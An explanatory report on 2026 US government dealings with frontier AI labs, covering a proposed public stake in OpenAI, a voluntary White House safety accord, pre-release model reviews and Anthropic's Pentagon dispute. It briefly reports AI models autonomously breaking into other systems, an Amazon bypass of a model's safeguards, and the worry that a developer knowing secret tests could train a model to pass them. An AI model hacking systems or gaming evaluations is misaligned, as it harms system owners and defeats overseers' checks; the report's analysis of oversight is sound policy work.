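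The 5% figure comes from a Financial Times report of 2 July, which Deutscher (2026) summarised in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. OpenAI wanted other labs to give up a similar share, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), whose source called the talks very preliminary.

Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, and Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* reported that an unnamed source again denied that Anthropic had discussed a stake, though the company declined to comment. Anthropic was exploring other ways to share the gains, including a "digital dividend" paid to Americans from taxes on the AI sector, according to The Financial Express. Such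 a tax could fund payments without making the government a shareholder. Anthropic also supported giving people investment accounts, with priority for those whose jobs AI threatens. Dario Amodei wrote that the main challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", Fortune (2026) reported.

Any deal would probably need an act of Congress, where the idea has sceptics in the president's own party, including Senator Cynthia Lummis, who called it a "head-scratcher". Meanwhile, backers from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue led OpenAI's autumn funding round, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. The company plans to list on the stock market in 2027. A gift of shares to the government might be harder to arrange after the listing, because it would come at the expense of public shareholders,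 some of whom might sue.

### What the government got from Intel and US Steel

Owning shares can bring several different powers. Votes help to choose a company's directors and approve its mergers. A seat on the board brings access to confidential plans, and dividends bring a share of the profits. A veto blocks particular decisions, however few shares its holder has. The government can negotiate for some of these without the others, as it did in its two best-known deals:

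| | Intel | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Up to 433.3 million shares, about 10% | One special "class G" share |
| What the government gave | $8.87 billion in grants it had already promised | Approval of a foreign takeover |
| Votes | Must follow the board, with exceptions | Elects one director |
| Board seat | None | One |
| Access to information | No special rights | Through its director |
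| Dividends | The same as other shareholders | None |
| Vetoes | None | Nearly a dozen kinds of decision |
| Can it sell? | Yes, after a year | No |

The chip maker Intel had won grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. In August 2025 it agreed to issue shares to the government in return for money it had expected to receive without giving up any ownership. GovCon Wire reported that the administration described the stake as passive, with no governance or information rights. Some of the detailed terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's notice to investors, are less passive than that description suggests.

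The Commerce Department must vote its Intel shares as the company's board recommends, except on anything that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government or its ability to keep to the agreement. The department also holds warrants to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each if Intel's ownership of its contract chip-making business falls below 51% within five years. Intel can still sell that business, but doing so might let the government buy those shares cheaply. A similar clause could let the government influence an AI lab without voting any shares, for instance if the warrants took effect when the lab stopped supplying classified networks.

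The payment terms also favour the government. Intel put 158.7 million of the shares into escrow, to be released as it receives $3.17 billion from the Secure Enclave programme. If Intel never receives some of that money, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free. It could pay none of the $3.17 billion and still collect about 79 million shares.

Axios reported in July 2026 that the government's Intel shares had risen in value by nearly 400%, though chip stocks in general had also risen sharply.

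In 2025, the Japanese company Nippon Steel got federal approval to buy US Steel by agreeing to give the US government what officials call a golden share. The share gives the government control over some company decisions, but according to the law firm Cravath, it brings no economic benefit and the government cannot sell it. Lutnick said that without the president's consent, the companies could not cut or delay $14 billion of promised investment, move production or jobs abroad, or close plants before certain dates, as Holland and Alper reported for Reuters. Nippon wanted these powers to expire after three or four years, but The Spokesman-Review reported that Lutnick's team insisted on making them permanent.

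The powers over U.S. Steel are also unusually personal to Trump. He or someone he chooses exercises them while he is president, but under any other president they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to PublicSource. Trump used them in November 2025 to appoint a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, to the board and to choose a Commerce under secretary to decide on requests for consent (Trump 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

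The government's control over OpenAI would depend more on the terms of its shares than on the reported 5% figure. On Intel's terms, 5% would give it hardly any direct influence over which models OpenAI builds or what the military may do with them. A single share on US Steel's terms could be enough to stop OpenAI from moving its computing abroad or withdrawing a model from the Pentagon. No report has described a golden share in an AI lab as part of the talks, but a government that reviews the labs' models before release has the same kind of bargaining power that it had over Nippon Steel.

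### What 5% of OpenAI would be worth

OpenAI's latest funding round was expected to value it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that price, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, up from $42.6 billion at the March valuation that reporters used in July. That is about 31,000 times the roughly $2 million the Pentagon has obligated under its prototype agreement with OpenAI. This compares the value of an asset with a payment, but it shows how the relationship would change. If OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the government would lose $625 million, more than three times the agreement's $200 million ceiling.

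The labs' high valuations would also make an Intel-style purchase expensive, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor. A 5% stake in OpenAI would cost $62.5 billion, seven times what the government agreed to pay for 10% of Intel. The high price explains why the talks centred on donations.

Divided among 340 million Americans, $62.5 billion would be a one-time payment of about $184 each. The government could make that payment only by selling the shares, because OpenAI isn't expected to pay regular dividends soon. Rinehart expected none "in any normal sense for a very long time" and asked what an equity share would then mean. Presumably, the public would own something that might grow, as Intel's shares did. But households would notice the money only if OpenAI grew many times over or the other labs joined in.

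### The case for a public stake

If AI becomes as valuable as the labs expect, wages could fall or stagnate for many people while the owners of a few companies become extraordinarily rich. The best argument for government ownership is that the government's shares would gain value as this gap grew, without Congress having to pass a new tax each time. Advocates often cite Alaska, which put oil revenue into a permanent fund and pays its residents a yearly dividend. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, told The Financial Express that the country's public infrastructure belongs to its citizens. Supporters add that the labs built their models largely from data the public created.

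Some supporters think OpenAI's offer is far too small. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NOTUS that the government should refuse "tip money" and take half of the companies' equity, as Sanders also proposes. A 50% stake would bring in ten times as much as a 5% stake, but it would also give the government effective control of the labs, which is a much bigger change than a dividend and needs its own justification.

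A tax could do most of what a small stake would. Some proposals would instead put a levy on AI tokens or take a fixed percentage of the companies' pre-tax income. A government can tax a company without caring much whether it beats its rivals. The main advantage of shares is that they gain value as soon as investors expect future profits, whereas a young company that reinvests everything may pay little income tax for years.

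### Owner, customer and regulator

Critics worry most that owning shares would conflict with the government's other roles. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, told NOTUS that the government might become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules because the rules "could reduce the value of its own investment". At the time of the proposal, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, a decision that could have moved the company's value by many billions of dollars. A 5% stake would have given the government a financial reason to approve the release.

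Lutnick's position shows how closely regulating AI companies and managing government shares in them could overlap. In June 2026 Trump put him in charge of new export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the Commerce Department lifted them at the start of July. If he had also been running a fund of AI shares, his decisions about the controls would have affected its value. Semafor suggested that the controls might be a first step towards getting shares from the companies, though no evidence has emerged that anyone discussed such a trade.

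A shareholding might also change who pays if a lab fails. OpenAI disowned the idea of a federal backstop in November 2025, but a government with a $62.5 billion stake would find it harder to let the company collapse. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. An investor in both companies told Axios that OpenAI's proposal looked like a political move to win favour. Altman may sincerely want to share the gains, since he has promoted similar ideas for some time, but the gift would also be useful to OpenAI.

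The conflict could also protect a lab. If the government had owned part of Anthropic, the president might have thought harder before ordering every agency to stop using its technology. That protection would be unreliable, because officials who want to punish a company wouldn't lose their own money by doing so. Intel warned its investors that its agreement bound only the Commerce Department, and that no other agency had promised to refrain from "otherwise impeding" the deal.

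### One owner of several rivals

If the government owned shares only in OpenAI, it would have a reason to favour OpenAI over the other labs. Taking the same percentage of every lab would remove that reason but give the government a reason to prefer less competition, because an owner of several competitors gains less when they compete.

Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices and wins so many customers that its value rises by $10 billion. Anthropic's value falls by $8 billion and Google's by $7 billion, and customers save the $5 billion difference. Someone who owns 5% of OpenAI alone gains $500 million. Someone who owns 5% of all three companies gains the same $500 million on OpenAI but loses $400 million on Anthropic and $350 million on Google, so they lose $250 million overall and would prefer that OpenAI not cut its prices.

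A shareholder in several competing companies could weaken competition without telling anyone to keep prices high. It could vote for cautious directors, or never press managers to take business from a rival. Even a small stake can give it influence if the other shareholders are scattered and seldom vote together. If it has access to confidential information at several of the companies, it could also pass plans between them, even by accident. After years of debate, economists still disagree about whether large investment funds, which own small stakes in many competing airlines and banks, weaken competition in this way.

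A passive 5% stake on Intel's terms would probably not be enough alone. The government would have to follow each board's recommendations on most votes and would have no special access to information. As a customer, it would still want low prices, since each extra dollar it paid a lab would bring back at most five cents through its shares. It already has a larger interest in the labs' profits through the 21% federal corporate tax. On a taxable profit of $10 billion, the tax could bring in $2.1 billion, while 5% of what remained would be worth $395 million.

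The corporate tax is less worrying than the shares, however, because it covers nearly every company. When a bank pays more for AI, its taxable profit falls, which roughly offsets the extra tax from the lab. The government would have no such offset if it owned shares in only a few labs. The president can also boast about a rising share price, as the White House has done with Intel.

The greater danger is that the government would hold shares while also having powers that no investment fund has. Intel's notice listed among its risks the government's "substantial additional powers with respect to the laws and regulations impacting the Company". Officials can delay a model's release, restrict its export or hold up a data centre. If they wanted to protect the value of a portfolio of AI shares, they could treat all the labs in it leniently or obstruct a new competitor, without casting a shareholder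 vote. They would have these powers even if the stake were small, though a small stake would give them only a little more reason to use them this way.

Holding non-voting shares in a fund that the president cannot direct would reduce the risk. Bessent's plan to put the shares into Trump Accounts would go further in one respect, because officials would no longer hold them. But millions of families would own shares in the labs, and politicians might be even more reluctant to do anything that lowered the share price.

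## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The government persuaded the labs to make these commitments together, but it has not become a part-owner of any lab. As Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *AISN #83* (2026), the accord is about AI in general, despite its name, and includes the models these companies are building now.

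### What the companies signed

The accord, which Trump posted on Truth Social, consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed for their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was presenting new products at the company's developer conference that day.

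The text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It gave no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Layer | What it involves | Date agreed in December |
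|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assessing the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
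| Board committee | Independent directors who hear from the staff and auditors and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls, which are organised much like banks' financial controls, have to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems on their own. This last item came from recent experience, as Anthropic had by then reported four break-ins by its models, and Meta had joined it and OpenAI in disclosing such incidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the company's own incidents, and that executives had dismissed those concerns.

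The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. For now, a company that ignored the accord would face bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, might treat a broken safety promise as deception, but the accord gives it no new power to do so.

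Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to think the job was largely done, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord is more specific than the promises that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023. Some of those promises called for outside oversight but did not say who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. The new accord requires each company to have an auditor and a board committee to receive the findings. But each company hires its own auditor, and AI auditors do not yet face rules equivalent to those for financial auditors. Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets what those auditors must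 check, and regulators can punish them for doing it badly.

### The December meeting

The deadlines should make it easier to check whether the companies are keeping their promises, since all six are due to have an auditor by New Year's Day. It will be harder to tell whether the audits are any good, because the companies have not agreed when auditors must finish their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also promised "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which could mean one minimum for all six or a separate one written by each company. The accord also commits them to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a common minimum seems likely eventually.

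The officials at the December meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), Trump did not say at the launch what powers the group would have. It adopted a charter later that month.

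The meeting also addressed recent discoveries by some AI companies that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The White House said that the task force and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That may be true, and a calm statement may have prevented a panic. But the companies making such discoveries are best placed to contradict the government about them, and here the White House spoke for all six companies.

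### Anthropic's signature

Amodei signed the accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. There is little evidence that it was a peace offering, despite the timing. As Mascellino describes it, the accord covers safety controls and who checks them, but not what the government may do with a model it has bought. It neither restores Anthropic's access to the Pentagon nor asks the company to drop its two exceptions. Two weeks after signing, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear its case.

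Anthropic probably gave up little by signing. Amodei is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, and the accord committed its signatories to less than that. If it had refused, Anthropic would have been the only major lab unwilling to promise outside audits, an odd position for a company that presents itself as unusually careful.

The administration had dealt with procurement separately. On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that links one clause directly to the Anthropic dispute. According to that analysis, the White House wants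 to reduce suppliers' freedom to interrupt, degrade or modify their models during national-security missions. The memorandum presumably applies mainly to national-security work, since GSA agreed a new discount with Anthropic for civilian agencies in October.

The administration lets companies write their own safety controls, with no penalty for failing, but it has told agencies to drop a supplier that keeps usage restrictions.

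### How officials gained a say over releases

Federal officials also gained influence in 2026 over when labs release their models. This began with Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos, which the company released in April only to selected organisations. By early May the White House was considering a group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release, according to press reports relayed in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026).

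On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly asked for 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after lobbying. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

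Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to bar anyone who wasn't a US national from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which the company had released to the public that week, was a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. The ban covered foreign staff at American companies, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. In a report carried by Newsday, the Associated Press called the ban the most significant federal step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

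Officials acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was but trained a new filter, which the company says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls.

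Anthropic had to agree to conditions. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The condition on future models matters most because it gives officials a continuing role in products Anthropic has not built yet.

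There is little evidence that the ban was another punishment for defying the Pentagon. It also affected the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos, and Reuters had reported earlier in June that relations between Anthropic and parts of the government were improving. OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, also came under pressure and limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners in late June, reportedly at the government's request. The government did give Anthropic an order after only holding a conversation with OpenAI, though Amazon's report may explain some of the difference.

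OpenAI had said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default, but on 4 August it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss a framework for them. The companies agreed to the framework, which remains voluntary, but the administration said it would not publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

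Nolan's sources said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. Labs submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. Employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. If "employees" means the lab's own staff, as Nolan suspects, a lab could lose up to a month's use of its best model for its own research.

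The government has good reason to want these reviews. A model that can find security holes faster than people can patch them could do serious damage within days of its release, and the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no lab does. Keeping the exact tests secret also makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. It is less clear why the public can't be told which kinds of model need a review or who carries it out.

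Critics with different politics made versions of this complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook that only tech companies can read "doesn't work", and in September it joined a coalition asking the White House to publish the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a frontier AI bill, wants a civilian agency in charge. Smaller labs worry that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval, which smaller labs may have no way to get for their own models.

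In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, a supposedly independent civilian testing body, to report informally to a White House office.

Under current law, a lab may decline a review and release its model anyway, so "licensing" is too strong a word. But every lab saw in June that the Commerce Department could in effect take a model off the market within about a day, so few will want to risk declining a review.

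### Regulation by agreement, or a meeting with the customer

The accord can be read as ordinary regulation by agreement. Each lab has a reason to skimp on safety, because a lab that spends an extra month on checks may lose customers to one that doesn't. If all of them promise the same checks, being careful puts each at less of a disadvantage. Other industries have written their own safety standards long before any legislature adopted them. A shared minimum was overdue after a summer in which models from three rival companies broke into other people's systems.

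The list of signatories fits this reading fairly well, because it differs from the list of Pentagon suppliers. Anthropic and Meta signed, although neither was among the eight companies with classified-network agreements in May. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection had such agreements but did not sign.

A more suspicious reading is that rivals now agree on how they will all behave, and do so in meetings with officials whose agencies also buy from them. The task force doesn't buy AI, but Michael's department does, and he has spent much of 2026 trying to get labs to accept all lawful uses. The NSA uses Mythos, reportedly with help from Anthropic's engineers, and its director also decides which models the government should review. Competitors who meet to agree on their conduct would normally worry about the FTC, which enforces competition law. With Ferguson, its chairman, in the room, they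 may worry less, although he could also stop them from agreeing on things they shouldn't, such as prices.

These interpretations lead to different predictions. If the accord is regulation by agreement, the standards should become public, other companies should be able to join on the same terms, and some audits should produce findings that embarrass the companies that paid for them. Congress might eventually put the rules into law. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon should not affect how officials judge Anthropic's safety controls.

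If the suspicious reading is right, the meetings will drift from safety towards what models must do for the government. For example, a common standard might limit how often a model may refuse official requests. The companies and the task force would keep audit findings to themselves, and the government would be more patient with a lab it favours than with a lab in court. The labs' public positions on surveillance and weapons would also become more similar, even where no contract required it.

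The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic is still suing the government, and Amodei openly disagreed with Sacks about whether the accord was enough. Both facts count against a common front. But the review framework is still secret, and the joint position on cryptography is a small example of what the suspicious reading predicts. It is only one example, and it comes from the White House's account of the meeting.

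The January standards should be more informative, especially in how they use the word "alignment". The accord calls for companies to monitor their models' alignment, which AI researchers usually take to mean whether a model does what its developers intend. Lutnick used the word differently when the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. He wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. If the companies adopt Lutnick's meaning, an auditor could be checking a model's loyalty to the government as well as its safety.

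## Whether the labs and the state form one bloc

The accord is the latest of seven cases in which the government and the labs have drawn closer or, in Anthropic's case, fallen out. They compare as follows on the six questions that help to tell whether the companies act as one body with the state:

| Case | Who owns the lab | Money from the state | Same terms? | Refusal | Information and staff | Rivalry |
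|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreements | Investors | About $2 million obligated to each | Mostly | Anthropic kept two limits | Briefings both ways | Separate deals |
| Dollar deals | Investors | Almost none at first | Similar offers, different prices | Anthropic dropped, then readmitted | Usage data | Price war |
| Data-centre help | Investors | Land, permits, tax relief | Same rules, unequal deals | No known test | Some shared science | Separate sites |
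| Anthropic's exclusion | Investors | A small contract lost | One lab held out | Punished, but survived | Some agencies kept using Claude | Rivals took the work |
| Classified networks | Investors | Undisclosed | Same core term, different limits | Google had left a drone contest unpunished | Engineers on site | Separate deals |
| Proposed shares | The state, in part | None; the state would gain | OpenAI wanted equal shares | Anthropic reportedly not in talks | Depends on the terms | Might weaken |
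| September accord | Investors | None | One text | Voluntary | Joint meetings | Common standards |

Under every deal signed so far, investors still own the labs, the government pays them little, and the labs still compete for customers. Contract terms are most alike for the work closest to state power. Civilian agencies pay different prices for different chatbots, but every company on the classified networks has accepted lawful use as the standard.

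The consequences of refusing vary most, and they seem to depend on what the lab refuses and which officials it offends. Google could withdraw from a weapons project, while Anthropic could return to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon.

The labs also deal collectively with the government more than they used to, through the release reviews, the accord and the Pentagon's planned working group.

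Private ownership and a lack of federal income don't show that a lab is independent of the state, because such a lab could still do everything officials ask, out of conviction or fear. A bloc also doesn't have to include every lab. The Pentagon only needs enough suppliers, so the eight companies on its classified networks could form a bloc with it while Anthropic stayed outside.

### The argument for a bloc

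The US government is the labs' only military buyer. It has obtained nearly the same permission from all of them, exchanges plans with them, and punished the lab that refused as a warning to the others. Companies in this position will learn what officials want and supply it, so the number of labs hardly matters.

American military work has a single buyer, but the labs' business as a whole does not. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub 2026), gives Lockheed Martin's contracting revenue in fiscal year 2025 as $76 billion, about 9,500 times what Pentagon records show it has committed to the four labs' prototype agreements combined. Lockheed could hardly survive without the government, whereas losing this income would have little effect on OpenAI or Google.

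Military sales can grow quickly, though. Toh and Ayoub found that Palantir's annual defence revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and that Anduril's rose from $27 million to $912 million in six years. But even $900 million a year would be less than 2% of OpenAI's current revenue.

A more convincing view is that the labs face a single government that both regulates them and buys from them. Westword reported that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to its Mythos model. A company that needs official goodwill may treat such an objection as an order. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the Trump administration's interventions in business form a single, evolving pattern, which people have missed by looking at them one at a time. That may be true of the economy in general, but there is little evidence that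 officials have combined their powers over the labs, for example by delaying a data centre to win a contract term.

The contracts share terms, but a single buyer that insists on standard wording can produce that match without any help from the labs. Tacit collusion, in which rivals come to act alike by watching each other, fits poorly because the labs cannot see most of each other's contracts. Why the terms match makes no difference to people whom the military might watch or target; differences between the contracts matter more to them, such as OpenAI's control of its own safety software, if OpenAI uses that control.

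The Pentagon may also have judged contract terms by which lab proposed them. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast episode on the dispute, says the government accepted OpenAI's conditions for ending a contract, though it had found the same conditions intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier. Outsiders can't properly check this without both full contracts. If it's true, a lab on good terms with officials can get concessions that a critic can't, which would give every lab a reason not to criticize the government publicly.

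Some of the information that labs share with the government is what any regulator would want. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Letting officials test a model doesn't make a lab part of the state, just as showing regulators trial results doesn't make a drug company part of it. The advice that labs give the Pentagon on strategy is more worrying, because the labs are then helping to decide what their own customer will want.

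The punishment of Anthropic is the best evidence for a bloc. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) said the punishment showed how far the administration would go to make large technology companies comply. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Hegseth's statement was so broad that it could only be "a power play aimed at destroying the company".

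The punishment's effect on other labs is harder to show. xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. OpenAI was already negotiating and signed on the day of the punishment, having known of the threat for a few days at most. Only Google had two months to watch what happened to Anthropic before signing. It accepted looser terms than OpenAI had, which could reflect fear of punishment or simply a desire for the work. The punishment may have more effect on the next lab that considers refusing a government demand.

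### The argument against

Opponents of the view that the labs and the state form one bloc can correctly point out that the sums are trivial, the labs are fierce rivals, government agencies disagree with each other, and the lab that refused is still growing. But some of these facts are weaker evidence against that view than they seem.

The contracts are too small to make the labs dependent on the government for revenue, but the government could still have leverage over them because export controls or a tariff on chips could cost a lab far more than any contract brings in.

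Rivalry can even push the labs towards the state. Companies seeking the same customer compete partly by being easy to work with, and a lab that wants a rival's contract can offer to ask for fewer limits. The labs would then remain rivals while giving officials more and more of what they want. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026) also suggests that rivalry among military suppliers may not last, citing the mergers after 1993 that reduced 51 main defence contractors to 5.

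Competition still helps by giving labs reasons to examine each other's models and to advertise being safer, and by letting engineers move to a competitor if they dislike their employer's military work. Some companies even side with a rival against the government, which is the opposite of forming a bloc with it. Wiblin counts OpenAI and Microsoft among the supporters of Anthropic's case, though OpenAI only told officials that it opposed the designation and filed no brief of its own in Washington.

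Disagreement among agencies is better evidence against a single bloc, because it is hard for a company to act as one with a government whose agencies disagree. The Axios report on model testing appeared four days after the Pentagon announced its classified suppliers without Anthropic. The Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a security risk while another department had an agreement to examine the company's newest models, and the National Security Agency reportedly used one of them.

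But presidents can end such disagreements. Trump's order against Anthropic covered every agency, and agencies could return to using Claude only because a court suspended the order. Anthropic therefore owes its place in the civilian government to judges at least as much as to friendly officials.

Anthropic's survival strongly supports this view. Its revenue kept rising, although it says the designation damaged its reputation before a planned stock listing, according to a Reuters report in Defense News. A smaller lab with fewer private customers might not have lasted until the first court hearing. Despite Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon got what it wanted from other labs.

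### Why four suppliers can be a weaker check than one

Having more suppliers can make it less likely that refusals block a use. Suppose officials want to use a model for something lawful but objectionable, and each lab they ask has a 20% chance of refusing. This figure is illustrative and does not estimate how any real lab behaves. A single supplier would block the use 20% of the time. Four suppliers deciding independently would block it only if all four refused, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

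The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that the use is blocked |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 20% |
| Four suppliers that decide independently | 0.16% |
| Four that share one decision half the time and otherwise decide independently | About 10% |
| Four that always decide alike | 20% |
| Four, one of which never refuses | 0% |
| Four, but only one has a good enough model | 20% |
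| Four that all refuse if any one of them does | 59% |

Refusals would probably be correlated in practice. Engineers at different labs read the same research and often share the same worries, so what appals one lab's staff may appal the others'. That raises the chance of a block above 0.16%. But labs can share a fear of the government too. If the first lab to refuse is punished and each of the other three then refuses with a probability of only 0.05, the chance of a block falls to 0.0025%, or one in 40,000.

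The government's access to AI depends more on the most compliant supplier than on the average one. If xAI, for example, would agree to any lawful use, the government could still use Grok for lawful tasks that the other three labs refused. A model with public weights has a similar effect, because its maker can't withdraw a copy that the military already has.

A lab far ahead of its rivals regains much of the power of a sole supplier. Anthropic was close to this position in February 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks. Even then, Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon by only about seven months, the time it took to move off Claude. A lead also gives the government more reason to coerce a lab, and Hegseth did threaten to compel Anthropic to supply its model.

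But when a use needs a model, a cloud service and a data platform together, any of the three suppliers can stop the work. If each has the same 0.2 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 49%. Toh and Ayoub note that the military reached Anthropic's model through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. In principle this gave all three companies a veto, but Palantir's platform could run another lab's model, so Anthropic was the easiest of the three to replace.

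Joint refusal would be the strongest check, but the labs have not managed it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that technology workers urged Amazon and Microsoft to take the same position as Anthropic after it was banned. Both companies had signed classified agreements by May. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer might also break competition law. People who distrust the labs would also have good reason to dislike a cartel that could overrule an elected government 59% of the time. Congress could get the same effect more legitimately by forbidding the disputed use, which would bind every supplier.

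Having several labs does more to expose abuses than to block them, because officials can go ahead if any one lab agrees, and any one lab can also tell the public. If each of four labs would independently reveal an abuse with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does is 59%, compared with 20% for a sole supplier. But labs can reveal only the abuses they know about. On a classified network they may not know, and cleared staff who do can go to prison for disclosing them.

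### What people expected

The best-known prediction that labs and state would merge came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in June 2024. Section IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", forecast some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 to build AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability. Aschenbrenner imagined "a more suave orchestration" rather than soldiers taking over the labs. The labs would more or less voluntarily merge, perhaps through defence contracts or a joint venture, and their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

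Aschenbrenner thought that only the government could protect the most powerful models from Chinese spies, and that competing companies would neglect safety when it mattered most. He also argued that no chief executive should command AI that might be powerful enough to overthrow the government. He pointed out that societies rely on elections, courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders to control nuclear weapons, rather than giving several companies their own arsenals.

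This argument is serious, and it is strongest on the danger of powerful executives. But it assumes that those institutions will keep working while the government gains a tool that could replace many of the people in them. A model trained to refuse rarely might carry out an illegal order that an officer could have refused, which would remove one of the safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far done worse than his technical ones. Dubach checked them in May 2026, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and found that the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this verdict is provisional. Private investors fund Stargate's data centres and the partners could not agree on who should lead, although The New Atlantis'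 *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* had described Stargate as a step towards a new Manhattan Project.

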